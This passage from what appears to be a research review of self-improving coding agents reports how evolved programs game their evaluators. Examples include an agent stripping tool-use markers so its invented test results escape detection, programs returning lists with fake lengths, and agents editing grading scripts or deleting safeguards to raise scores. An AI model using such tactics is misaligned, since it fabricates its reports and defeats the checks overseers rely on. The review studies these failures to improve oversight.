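In simulations where real improvements were small, the budget did harm. In one setting, it reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%, but it also reduced the number of real improvements accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which would have done little damage.

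The only certified trial on a learning system involved two decisions. An image classifier first adopted a version that scored 11.9 points better on 25,000 sampled images. It then rejected a version that had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain when retested. On separate images, the adopted version had gained 12.0 points, and the rejected one would have added 0.04. The trial shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to test its error rate. The revised paper treats its earlier learning runs as exploratory because the statistical bounds it shows for several of them did not support acceptance.

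As the allowance for each new test shrinks, improvements get harder to prove. Wu and colleagues show that if the evidence available to each test is limited in a certain way, the system will accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever and good proposals keep coming.

A strict test also rejects weak programs that lead to better ones. Two agents in the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored lower than their parents, so neither could have passed. Wei and colleagues distinguish keeping a program in the archive from adopting it for later work. A system could therefore keep doubtful programs as possible parents and run the compute-intensive test only on the one it intends to use.

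### Reusing the same test set

Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule needs new tasks in every round because each result influences the next edit. Keeping the tasks secret does not solve this, since even a series of yes-or-no answers reveals something about them.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when a system can safely reuse one validation set. In its example, a program separates points on a line with a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 59 can give any set of yes-or-no answers for 60 points, so once the program reaches that degree, a perfect score on 60 examples is no evidence that it has learned the right rule.

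The VC dimension of a family of programs, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible set of answers. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent can still learn from limited data, whatever the data are like, if and only if the family of all programs it could become has a bounded VC dimension. A rule that approves each edit for its immediate benefit can let the VC dimension grow past any bound.

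Under the "Two-Gate" rule, an edit must keep the agent within a family of capacity K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. It must also reduce the measured error by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n validation examples. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. The system can reuse the validation set because the guarantee covers the whole family at once. If K is 50 and n is 5,000, ε is about 0.10 (leaving out a constant factor), so an edit must reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points.

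The result is purely theoretical and would be hard to apply to a coding agent. Limiting the agent's code to 10 kilobytes would cap its capacity at around 80,000, which is far too high for a few hundred tasks to give any guarantee. This does not show that such agents overfit, because the theory covers the worst case, and large neural networks often do much better on new data than it predicts. For existing agents, the only way to find out is to measure their performance on tasks that were not used for selection.

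### When the test itself is wrong

More tasks and stricter thresholds reduce the effect of luck, but they do not correct an evaluator that gives wrong answers. Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule can allow for the evaluator's error if its size is known. If the evaluator may be wrong by 3 points about each program, the measured gain has to be 6 points larger than it otherwise would.

SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and several of its successors use, consists of 500 problems that engineers selected from 1,699 with the aim of having reliable tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. About a third of the 138 had tests that only accept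 details of one particular solution. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the problem description, so a correct fix fails if the function has another name. Another fifth of the problems had tests for features that are not in the description.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited sample, which was chosen for difficulty. The unaudited problems may include more flawed ones.

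OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the official solution to at least one problem, sometimes word for word. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The audit matters most for comparing the strongest models, which scored around 80% when OpenAI published it. The remaining failures at that level are largely due to bad problems, and a model can gain a few points by remembering the answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents scored between 20% and 50%, so they had plenty of sound problems left to solve. A test that rejects every solution gives every agent a zero, which wastes test attempts but does not change the ranking.

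Training exposure alone cannot explain the agents' improvement, because every agent used the same frozen language model. But a change to the scaffold could help the model use what it remembers, for example by making it think about how later versions of the software work. An edit could also get credit from a flawed test by leading an agent to guess expected names or add unrequested features. The audit did not examine evolved agents, so it does not show how often this happens.

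Agents' results on benchmarks they were not evolved on give some reassurance that the improvements are real. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models had trained on SWE-bench, and used Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. Flaws specific to SWE-bench cannot account for that gain. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent, a difference small enough to be noise.

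## How do evolved programs raise their scores without improving?

Retesting exposes a program that scored well by luck, but not one that scores well every time for the wrong reason.

Evaluators measure a proxy for what their designers want. The designers of a coding agent, for example, want working software, but their evaluator counts passed tests. A program can therefore raise its score without making the software work.

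A program can raise its score without improving, and without any intention to do so, because a system that copies programs by their scores keeps every variant that scores well, whatever the reason. Suppose one edit lets an agent fix five more software issues out of 100, and another makes the test report show five more passes than there were. Both children gain 5 points, so both have the same expected number of descendants.

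A false gain may also appear before a real one. If one edit in 10,000 brings a real gain of 5 points and one in 500 brings the same gain through a flaw in the test, the first gain is 20 times as likely to come from the flaw as from a real improvement. Producing more programs also makes it more likely that one will exploit a flaw. If each new program has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, a developer who writes a single program will probably never see an exploit, but a run that produces 2,000 programs has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

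### Three cases from digital evolution

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts of evolved programs and simulated creatures that surprised the researchers who evolved them. They note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the researchers wanted.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another project the test limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers changed the tests or forbade certain behaviour, and eventually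 got working repairs.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. To close this loophole, Krcah instead measured how far the creature's lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before, again without jumping. Each had a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, originally the lowest block, high into the air.

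Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

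Ofria found that the test environment always used the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they tested as slow and were not deleted. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves quickly. No program had to recognize the test, because the deletions removed fast programs that behaved the same everywhere and left the ones that happened to behave differently under test.

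Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and could then benefit in the main population. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying speeds along each lineage in the main population and deleted any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

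Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such cases occur. It does show that random mutation and selection are enough to produce behaviour that looks like deliberate cheating.

### When a language model writes the edits

A language model trained on a lot of test code can write an edit that exploits a common weakness in tests, whereas a random mutation would exploit one only by chance. The model can do this whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

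FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write programs for mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator to score them. One of its developers, Alexander Novikov, described some of its exploits for *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection. Some programs returned complex numbers when the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others changed the inputs they were given. In one case, the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. Novikov thinks evolving code is especially prone to such exploits because running code has many ways to affect the environment that scores it.

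*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI for research into computer systems, describes a program that had to work within a memory limit. The limit was undefined and caused an error, but the program caught the error and carried on without a limit. This could easily pass for good programming, because careful code often handles errors this way. Exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

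In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had models evolve programs that pack 26 circles into a square, and the more capable models exploited the scoring function more often. The study tested only one geometry problem, but the result makes sense because finding a flaw in a scoring function takes some of the same skill as finding a better algorithm.

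### What AlphaEvolve's users saw

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how this looks to people who use such a system. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. The study draws on interviews with the mathematicians, their messages and their experiment records.

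Each experiment needs a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate. Reward hacking was frequent, although the study gives no rate. One participant reported that the system had defined its own list type and changed what its length meant. Suppose a mathematician wants as many points as possible that satisfy some condition, and the evaluation function counts them by taking the length of the returned list. A program can return a list-like object that contains ten points but whose length is defined as a million.

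This exploit works even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. The function runs exactly as the mathematician wrote it, but it relies on a result from an object that the evolved program supplied. Protecting the evaluator's code from changes therefore doesn't protect the score if the evaluator accepts unchecked data from the program.

Bäuerle and colleagues had built a critique agent to catch such problems early. Before an experiment starts, this agent checks its set-up for patterns that had led to reward hacking in the past. It was good at finding common flaws, and participants found it helpful. But new exploits still emerged during the experiments, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence for how effective their tools are. (They also work at Google DeepMind,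 which makes AlphaEvolve.)

Participants mostly dealt with the problem by trial and error, running a short experiment, looking at the results, repairing the evaluation function and starting again. They could restart many times because they had no strict limit on computing. They seldom read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long, and instead looked at pictures and at the mathematical objects the programs produced. A mathematician can often see at a glance that a set of points is wrong, but errors are harder to spot in a coding agent's output because that output is code.

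### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent removed the evidence that the evaluator needed to detect a fault. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running the tool. This tended to happen when the record of its earlier work had become very long. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why that speed was expected, but it had not run any tests.

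Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to evolve agents that don't invent tool results. To detect invented results automatically, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. The model could see these log entries and tended to copy their format when it invented one. The evaluator therefore counted a result as invented if the markers appeared in text the model had written.

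Each agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented results. Once it had achieved that, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

In an experiment that ran for 150 rounds, agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried various solutions, such as deleting a claimed result from the model's text if the tool had not run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 without solving the problem, only two modifications after the initial agent. The second modification removed the markers from the log, although the instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so any results it invented contained none, and the evaluator did not detect them.

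Zhang and colleagues report observing this but don't say what first made them suspicious. They monitored the agents' code changes, and their paper prints the edit responsible. Comments in the new code describe the edit as a switch to a more structured format, so a reviewer could easily have taken it for tidying up. It may even have started as tidying up. The score would have been the same whether the edit was meant to defeat the detector or only to make the log neater.

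The researchers hid the detection code from the agents during self-modification because reward hacking was more common when the agents could see it. An agent that can read the scoring code presumably has a better idea of which edits will raise its score. Hiding the code made reward hacking less common but did not prevent it, because the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers.

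The honest solution deletes invented results, which removes the text that the evaluator searches for, just as removing the markers does. Zhang and colleagues reasonably count the deletion as progress, because the agent no longer acts on a false result. But an agent that deletes its invented results could receive the same score as one that never invents any.

This was a small experiment with three tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tested how well different language models improve agent scaffolds and found that only one, MiniMax M3, tried to evade a detector. Evasion may therefore be uncommon, but a single successful case could spread through a population.

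### How an inflated score spreads

A false score does more damage in an evolving population than in a one-time test of a single program, because it also affects which programs the later ones descend from. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is practically meaningless.

Suppose a population has 100 programs, and each gets offspring in proportion to its score. Ninety-nine of them score 40. The last one exploits a flaw and scores 100, and its offspring inherit the exploit. We can compare this with a population in which the last program has a real improvement that raises its score to 44:

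| Generation | Share with the exploit | Share with the real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 2.6% |

The real improvement would need about 48 generations to reach half the population. If both appeared in the same population, the improvement would almost certainly disappear, because the programs that have it would be competing with programs that score 100. (An archive slows this down. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, an agent that scores 100% has about 3.7 times the weight of one that scores 40%, if neither has children, and the honest agents stay available as parents.)

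The exploit also stops selection from preserving the programs' abilities. If a program scores 100 whatever it does, an edit that breaks its file editor does not lower the score, and its descendants inherit the broken editor. When the researchers repair the evaluator, these programs may do worse than the ones they replaced. More search does not help. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, more variants only brought the population to the wrong target sooner.

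Exploits also distort credit assignment. The edit that introduced the exploit gets credit for the largest gain in the run, and any other edits in the same program spread along with it. Scoring an ancestor by the results of its whole clade makes this worse. Suppose an ancestor passed 4 of 10 tests and one child passed 5 of 10 without cheating, so the clade's pass rate is 45%. A second child exploits the evaluator and passes everything. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more tests to promising agents, which normally corrects lucky scores, but this child passes those too. After it has taken 100 tests, the clade's pass rate is 109 of 120, or 91%, and the ancestor looks like an excellent parent.

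Exploits can spread between lineages too. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent that failed a task can study the log of an agent that passed it and adapt that agent's approach. If the agent that passed did so by exploiting the test, the one that failed may learn the exploit.

Sometimes a program can directly raise the scores of others. In another GenProg experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program in the population a perfect score, although they were all still broken. Their scores could no longer be used to choose among them.

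Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find the model's weaknesses. In one experiment, a second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the system's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some prompts were so strange that they confused the scoring model as well, which began to classify safe answers as unsafe. The search favoured these prompts, and its archive filled with attacks that did not work. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

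The search can also lose good programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes the evolution of rules for choosing what a language model keeps in its limited working memory. In one run, the best program in round 1,073 was legitimate, but the search did not retain it. The final winner, from round 1,264, got its score by changing code that it should have left alone. The researchers noticed the exploit and could still identify the earlier program, so they rejected the winner and reported the program from round 1,073 instead.

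## Why does self-modification make oversight harder?

The researchers who rejected that final program had a finished version to examine. In most oversight, someone likewise tests a finished program and decides whether it is acceptable before letting people use it. If the program keeps modifying itself, the version in use may differ from the one they tested.

### Approval covers one version

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that a safety guarantee checked at time *t* holds only for the program at that time. If self-modification stops before release, assessors can test the final version, but agents that keep learning while they work have no final version to test. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore argues that the harder question is whether each new capability preserves the safety of the previous one.

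Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how far agents can drift from their starting point. They compared agents before and after ordinary self-improvement, with nobody trying to corrupt them, and called the harmful changes "misevolution". One coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench. In another test, AFlow spent 20 rounds optimising a workflow for programming exercises. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful code:

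| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Complied, before | Complied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Two changes that didn't look dangerous made systems less safe. One was a new workflow that generated three answers and combined them. It tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. The other was training models on their own data, which made them less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

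Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task in which a security flaw would matter. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This figure shows that insecure tools are common, but it doesn't measure a change over time.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving personal assistant with a copy that could not modify itself. The researchers searched for tasks that the unmodified copy handled safely and the evolved one did not. In the resulting tests, the evolved assistants behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the unmodified copies in none, largely because of how the tasks were selected. Across all the candidate tasks, evolved assistants failed in 32% of attempts and unmodified ones in 24%. This is a fairer comparison, although the search still favoured tasks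 that would make evolved assistants fail.

### Faults that descendants inherit

A fault in retained code passes to every descendant until an edit removes it. If one edit in ten adds an unnoticed fault, a program ten edits from the start carries one fault on average and has a 65% chance of carrying at least one.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looks for such faults in the published records of real runs. It uses "harness tampering" to mean an edit that makes a program look better without improving it, or that breaks a rule about how the system should work. In its opening example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the program's measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

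They classify each case along two axes. One is the part of the loop where the fault occurs:

- execution, which runs a program
- evaluation, which turns its output into a score
- selection, which decides what to keep
- recording, which stores versions and results
- propagation, which supplies code, memory or records to later rounds

The other axis is the obligation that the edit violates:

| Obligation | What must be true |
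|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement is good evidence about its target |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result or event it represents |
| Procedural integrity | Calculations and decisions follow the required procedure |
| Authorization | Actions stay within the permitted boundary |
| Protected state | Protected files and other objects keep their required contents |
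| Provenance | Each item has the correct source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

Overwriting the accuracy is classified as a recording failure because the recorded value no longer faithfully represents the actual accuracy. This classification depends only on how the code changed, regardless of intent or whether the program benefited, so a finding is not necessarily a case of cheating.

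#### How well the auditors worked

Nobody knows for certain which edits in the real runs are tampering, so the researchers first tested auditors on edits they had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow. Each pair consisted of an edit that violated an obligation and a harmless edit at the same place with the same apparent purpose.

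The researchers tested eight language models with prompts alone, and also trained a simple text classifier and a small language model for the task. When an auditor had to find the tampering without being told where to look, the results included:

| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
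| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Even the best auditor missed about one in eight planted edits. Explaining the fault was harder than finding it, and Sol named the right part of the loop for only 49% of the planted tampering.

#### What they found in real runs

The researchers chose Luna for the real runs because it was cheap and fairly accurate. They examined four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but not its own scaffold:

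| System | Changes with a finding | Findings per change | Findings in the best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds were still in the final agent's ancestry after 80 to 100 rounds. The other systems with a traceable ancestry ran for at most 20 rounds, so they had less time to accumulate faults.

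The kinds of fault differed too. In Hyperagents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, while 30% of those in the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned recording. (The official evaluator of Hyperagents lies outside the code they can edit, so many of these edits presumably affected only the agents' own checks.)

These rates are uncertain because Luna also flags harmless edits. If Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, it will report tampering in 48% of changes that contain ten of them. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but without verified labels, the true rate could be well below 63% or 74%. Luna also misses some tampering, which lowers the measured rates.

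*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) provides more direct evidence that faults can persist. Contamination from a malicious benchmark often remained after the agents had evolved further on clean benchmarks.

### Safeguards that lower the score

A safeguard may slow an agent down or block an action that would have completed a task. If the score counts only completed tasks, a variant without the safeguard scores higher and gets more descendants. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calls this "safety erosion through selection".

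This can happen only if the safeguard is inside the editable code. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a gate that the agent can loosen or delete as just "another object of optimization".

The survey adds that erosion may be too gradual to notice. Suppose a filter blocks 100 dangerous commands, and each generation's edit lets four more through. A reviewer who compares each program only with its parent, and tolerates a loss of up to five, will approve every edit. After 20 generations, the filter will block only 20 of the commands.

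The survey mostly argues for these claims without testing them. It cites Shao and colleagues for safety erosion, but their main experiments measured refusals and insecure tools, not whether selection removes safeguards. The survey's own experiments tested whether planted attacks persist.

Liu and Long (2026) tested the mechanism directly in *Masked Erosion*. In one of their two environments, an agent's notes contain login details for several apps, some of which belong to another user. Four written safeguards specify whose details the agent may use. In most runs, each generation deleted one safeguard at random, and the system kept the new version if it did better on a batch of 40 tasks.

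With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either of two safeguards was enough to prevent nearly all misuse. Deleting one therefore caused almost no visible harm as long as the other remained. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked". If a deletion causes new harm in at most 5% of risky tasks, a check on *k* of them notices it with a probability of at most

1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>,

or 19% for four tasks. At the rate of harm they measured, the figure would be about 6%.

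They compared a system that accepted any higher score with one that required a statistically significant gain. The table shows how many runs ended without adequate protection. The costly safeguards come from the other environment, where an agent clears old entries from a simulated computer system:

| | Any higher score | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard costs little | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
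| The safeguards cost a lot | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

When the safeguards barely reduced task performance, most of the deletions were accepted by chance, and the significance test blocked them. When the safeguards reduced performance a lot, deleting them produced a real improvement, so many deletions passed the test. The agent completed 30% of ordinary tasks within its three-step limit when it had all four of these more restrictive safeguards, and 100% when it had none.

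Better measurement can make this problem worse, because a larger batch of tasks makes it easier to detect the gain from deleting a safeguard. When one safeguard lowered performance by 15 percentage points, all six runs with batches of 20 tasks stayed protected, but all six with batches of 40 lost their protection.

The loss of safety may stay hidden until something else changes, such as the model the agent runs on. When So and colleagues took final agents that were still safe with DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, those from runs without a significance test misused login details 30% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for agents from runs with the test. With two stronger models, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points.

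These experiments show that selection can remove safeguards, but not how often it does, because the researchers planted the deletions in 393 of their 411 runs. In the other 18, a language model asked to make the agent cheaper to run rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but it did weaken the checks inside them. The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times. It kept every rule about login details word for word, but two of its three final agents still misused login details with the weaker model because GEPA had added an instruction to log in with whatever the notes contained. The survey's stronger claims, that selection progressively removes all safety tools and that the loss is irreversible, are still conjecture.

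### When the improvement procedure changes

A reviewer can learn what to expect from an improvement procedure by reading the edits it has made. Suppose none of the *n* edits so far has weakened a safeguard. If the procedure is fixed and its edits are independent, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the share of harmful edits is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For 1,000 edits, the limit is 0.3%. If the procedure changed 20 edits ago, only the last 20 edits are direct evidence about the current procedure, and the limit rises to 14%. The older edits may still be informative if the change was small, but the reviewer has to find out how much the change affected later edits.

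Systems that can edit their own improvement procedure, such as Hyperagents, may need this assessment repeatedly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists keeping such systems safe as an open problem. There is little direct evidence of how quickly their edits become unpredictable.

One of Shao and colleagues' experiments shows how a good record can mislead even when the learning procedure stays the same. They simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety was stable up to round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the figures are rough, but the logs show what changed.

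### Tracing a harmful trait

Suppose an overseer discovers that one agent deletes files without asking. The overseer then has to find the modification that caused this, work out which other agents have the same problem, and check that the repair has removed it everywhere.

Take a population of six programs. A is the original, with children B and C. B has two children, D and E, and C has one, F:

| Program | Parent | Contains B's edit | Deletes without asking |
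|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | no | no |
| B | A | yes | yes |
| C | A | no | no |
| D | B | yes | no |
| E | B | yes | yes |
| F | C | no | yes |

The overseer first notices the problem in E and tests its ancestors. B has the problem and A does not, so the edit that produced B seems responsible.

Deleting B's whole clade, which consists of B, D and E, would not remove the trait from the archive. F would remain, and it has the trait too because it studied E's log and copied E's approach, as agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine can.

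D is a harder case because it inherited B's edit but behaves safely, thanks to a later check that requires confirmation. If a descendant drops the check to save time, the trait will return. Behavioural tests alone would miss D, and a search for B's edit alone would miss F.

The tests can also miss a rare trait. If B deletes files without asking in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 tests, and the overseer would then wrongly blame E's edit. The overseer would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once.

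Unsafe behaviour sometimes results from a combination of edits. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports 43 cases in which two individually safe edits produced unsafe behaviour together, and 18 that needed three. An investigator tracing the lineage would blame the last edit, although reverting any one of them might solve the problem. Checking combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical, since 20 edits contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

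Das and colleagues' comparison lets them attribute failures to self-modification as a whole, but not to a particular update. They acknowledge that attributing a failure to one update would require an agent that differs from the evolved one only in that update, and they leave this to future work.

After a repair, the archive can bring the trait back. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that when developers tighten the safety rules, old scores become outdated and can keep unsafe programs in the population. If B earned a high score partly by skipping confirmation, it remains likely to be chosen as a parent until the developers retest it under the new rules. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't undo everything the agent did. Wei and colleagues note that a rollback covers only the effects the recovery system was built to handle, so files deleted outside that system would stay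 deleted.

### Are code changes easier to audit than weights?

Developers can compare two versions of a scaffold line by line, but they cannot read a change to a model's weights in the same way. *Self-Harness* (2026) presents its system's edits as small, auditable and reversible. The system records each change and tests it before accepting it. This supports the view that scaffolds are easier to oversee than weights, although the study covers only limited edits on fixed benchmarks, not open-ended self-improvement.

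The number of changes makes human review difficult. The audit's totals imply about 450 changes in the Hyperagents records. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 150 hours. An overseer can save time by reading only the ancestry of the agent that people will use. For the Mendel Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent, that would mean reading three modifications. This makes the task manageable, but it can miss the origin of a behaviour copied from another lineage.

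Language models can read every change at little cost. Sol's test cost about 14 cents per sample, so auditing 80 changes of similar size would cost about $11, compared with roughly $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. But people still have to check the changes that the models flag, and Luna flagged 73.6% of the Hyperagents changes, or about 330. Luna also misses some tampering. If a lineage contains four tampering edits and Luna has a 74.9% chance of finding each, it has only a 31% chance of finding all four. Sol's chance is 57%.

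Reading the code may still not reveal what the agent will do. AFlow's new workflow looked innocuous, but it made the system refuse far fewer harmful requests. GEPA's edited notes were safe with one language model and unsafe with another. A scaffold's effect depends on the model that runs inside it, so an overseer who has read the whole scaffold still needs tests to learn how the two behave together.

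## Which protections keep selection reliable?

Anyone who tests an evolved program must be able to trust the tests. After H59, Lenat prevented EURISKO from modifying a small part of its own code. Designers of recent systems protect the evaluator, the test tasks and the records of results in the same way.

### The protected boundary

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolve scaffolds for agents that write secure code. Each answer has to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. A program may rewrite nearly everything in its own scaffold, down to the code that calls the language model, but nothing that scores it. Three measures enforce this:

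- Each evaluation runs in an isolated container with no network access and with limits on time, memory and processor use.
- The container holds neither the reference solutions nor the held-out tasks.
- Before every edit the system saves copies of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests, and it restores them afterwards. A change to any of them is gone before the child's evaluation begins.

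Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the container and the restored files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and every score rose to 100%. Yu and colleagues found no such protection in the code of Meta-Harness, an earlier system that rewrites a whole scaffold at a time, so its users have to add it from outside.

The scaffold's own tests are in the editable code, so a program that fails one could delete it. The system therefore checks that every named test condition in the parent still exists in the child.

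*Evo-Bench*, which compares how well language models improve agent scaffolds, cannot shut off the network for every task because some require web searches. To find out why a scaffold failed, the improving agent may read the logs, scores and expected answers for the validation tasks, but it may write only to the scaffold and a scratch area. A second agent attempts the tasks with a read-only copy of the scaffold, an empty workspace and task descriptions without answers. The scoring code and the count of evaluations used stay on the host computer, where neither agent can change them.

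The improving agent could still copy answers into the scaffold, since it can read the answers and edit the scaffold. The rules forbid this, and copied answers would not help on the 448 held-out tasks. The improving agent also works in its own fixed scaffold, which makes the separation easier to enforce than in a self-modifying system, where a program that has read the answers writes its own successor.

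The main drawback is the time required. In Yu and colleagues' system, building and attacking software in containers takes up most of each run. The boundary also stops a program from repairing a faulty test, so people have to do it.

Wei and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from accessing the final assessment, but warn that a program can still game a protected assessment. AlphaEvolve's programs did this by using lists that reported a false length. Yu and colleagues found a clearer case.

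### A perfect score inside the boundary

Yu and colleagues' main benchmark, SecRepoBench, uses real C and C++ projects with a stretch of code missing. The agent has to fill the gap so that the project works and a known vulnerability is gone. They used 30 tasks for the search and held out 60. Half of the held-out tasks involve the same kinds of crash as the search tasks, and half involve other kinds. The original agent's answers were both functional and secure on 14 of the 30 search tasks (46.7%).

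In one variant of the system, the model that proposes edits could read the grader's raw error output. The system accepted any child whose functional pass rate did not fall. All 30 answers passed the functional tests and withstood the attack, but when Yu and colleagues read the winning agent's logs, they found that its code was not secure.

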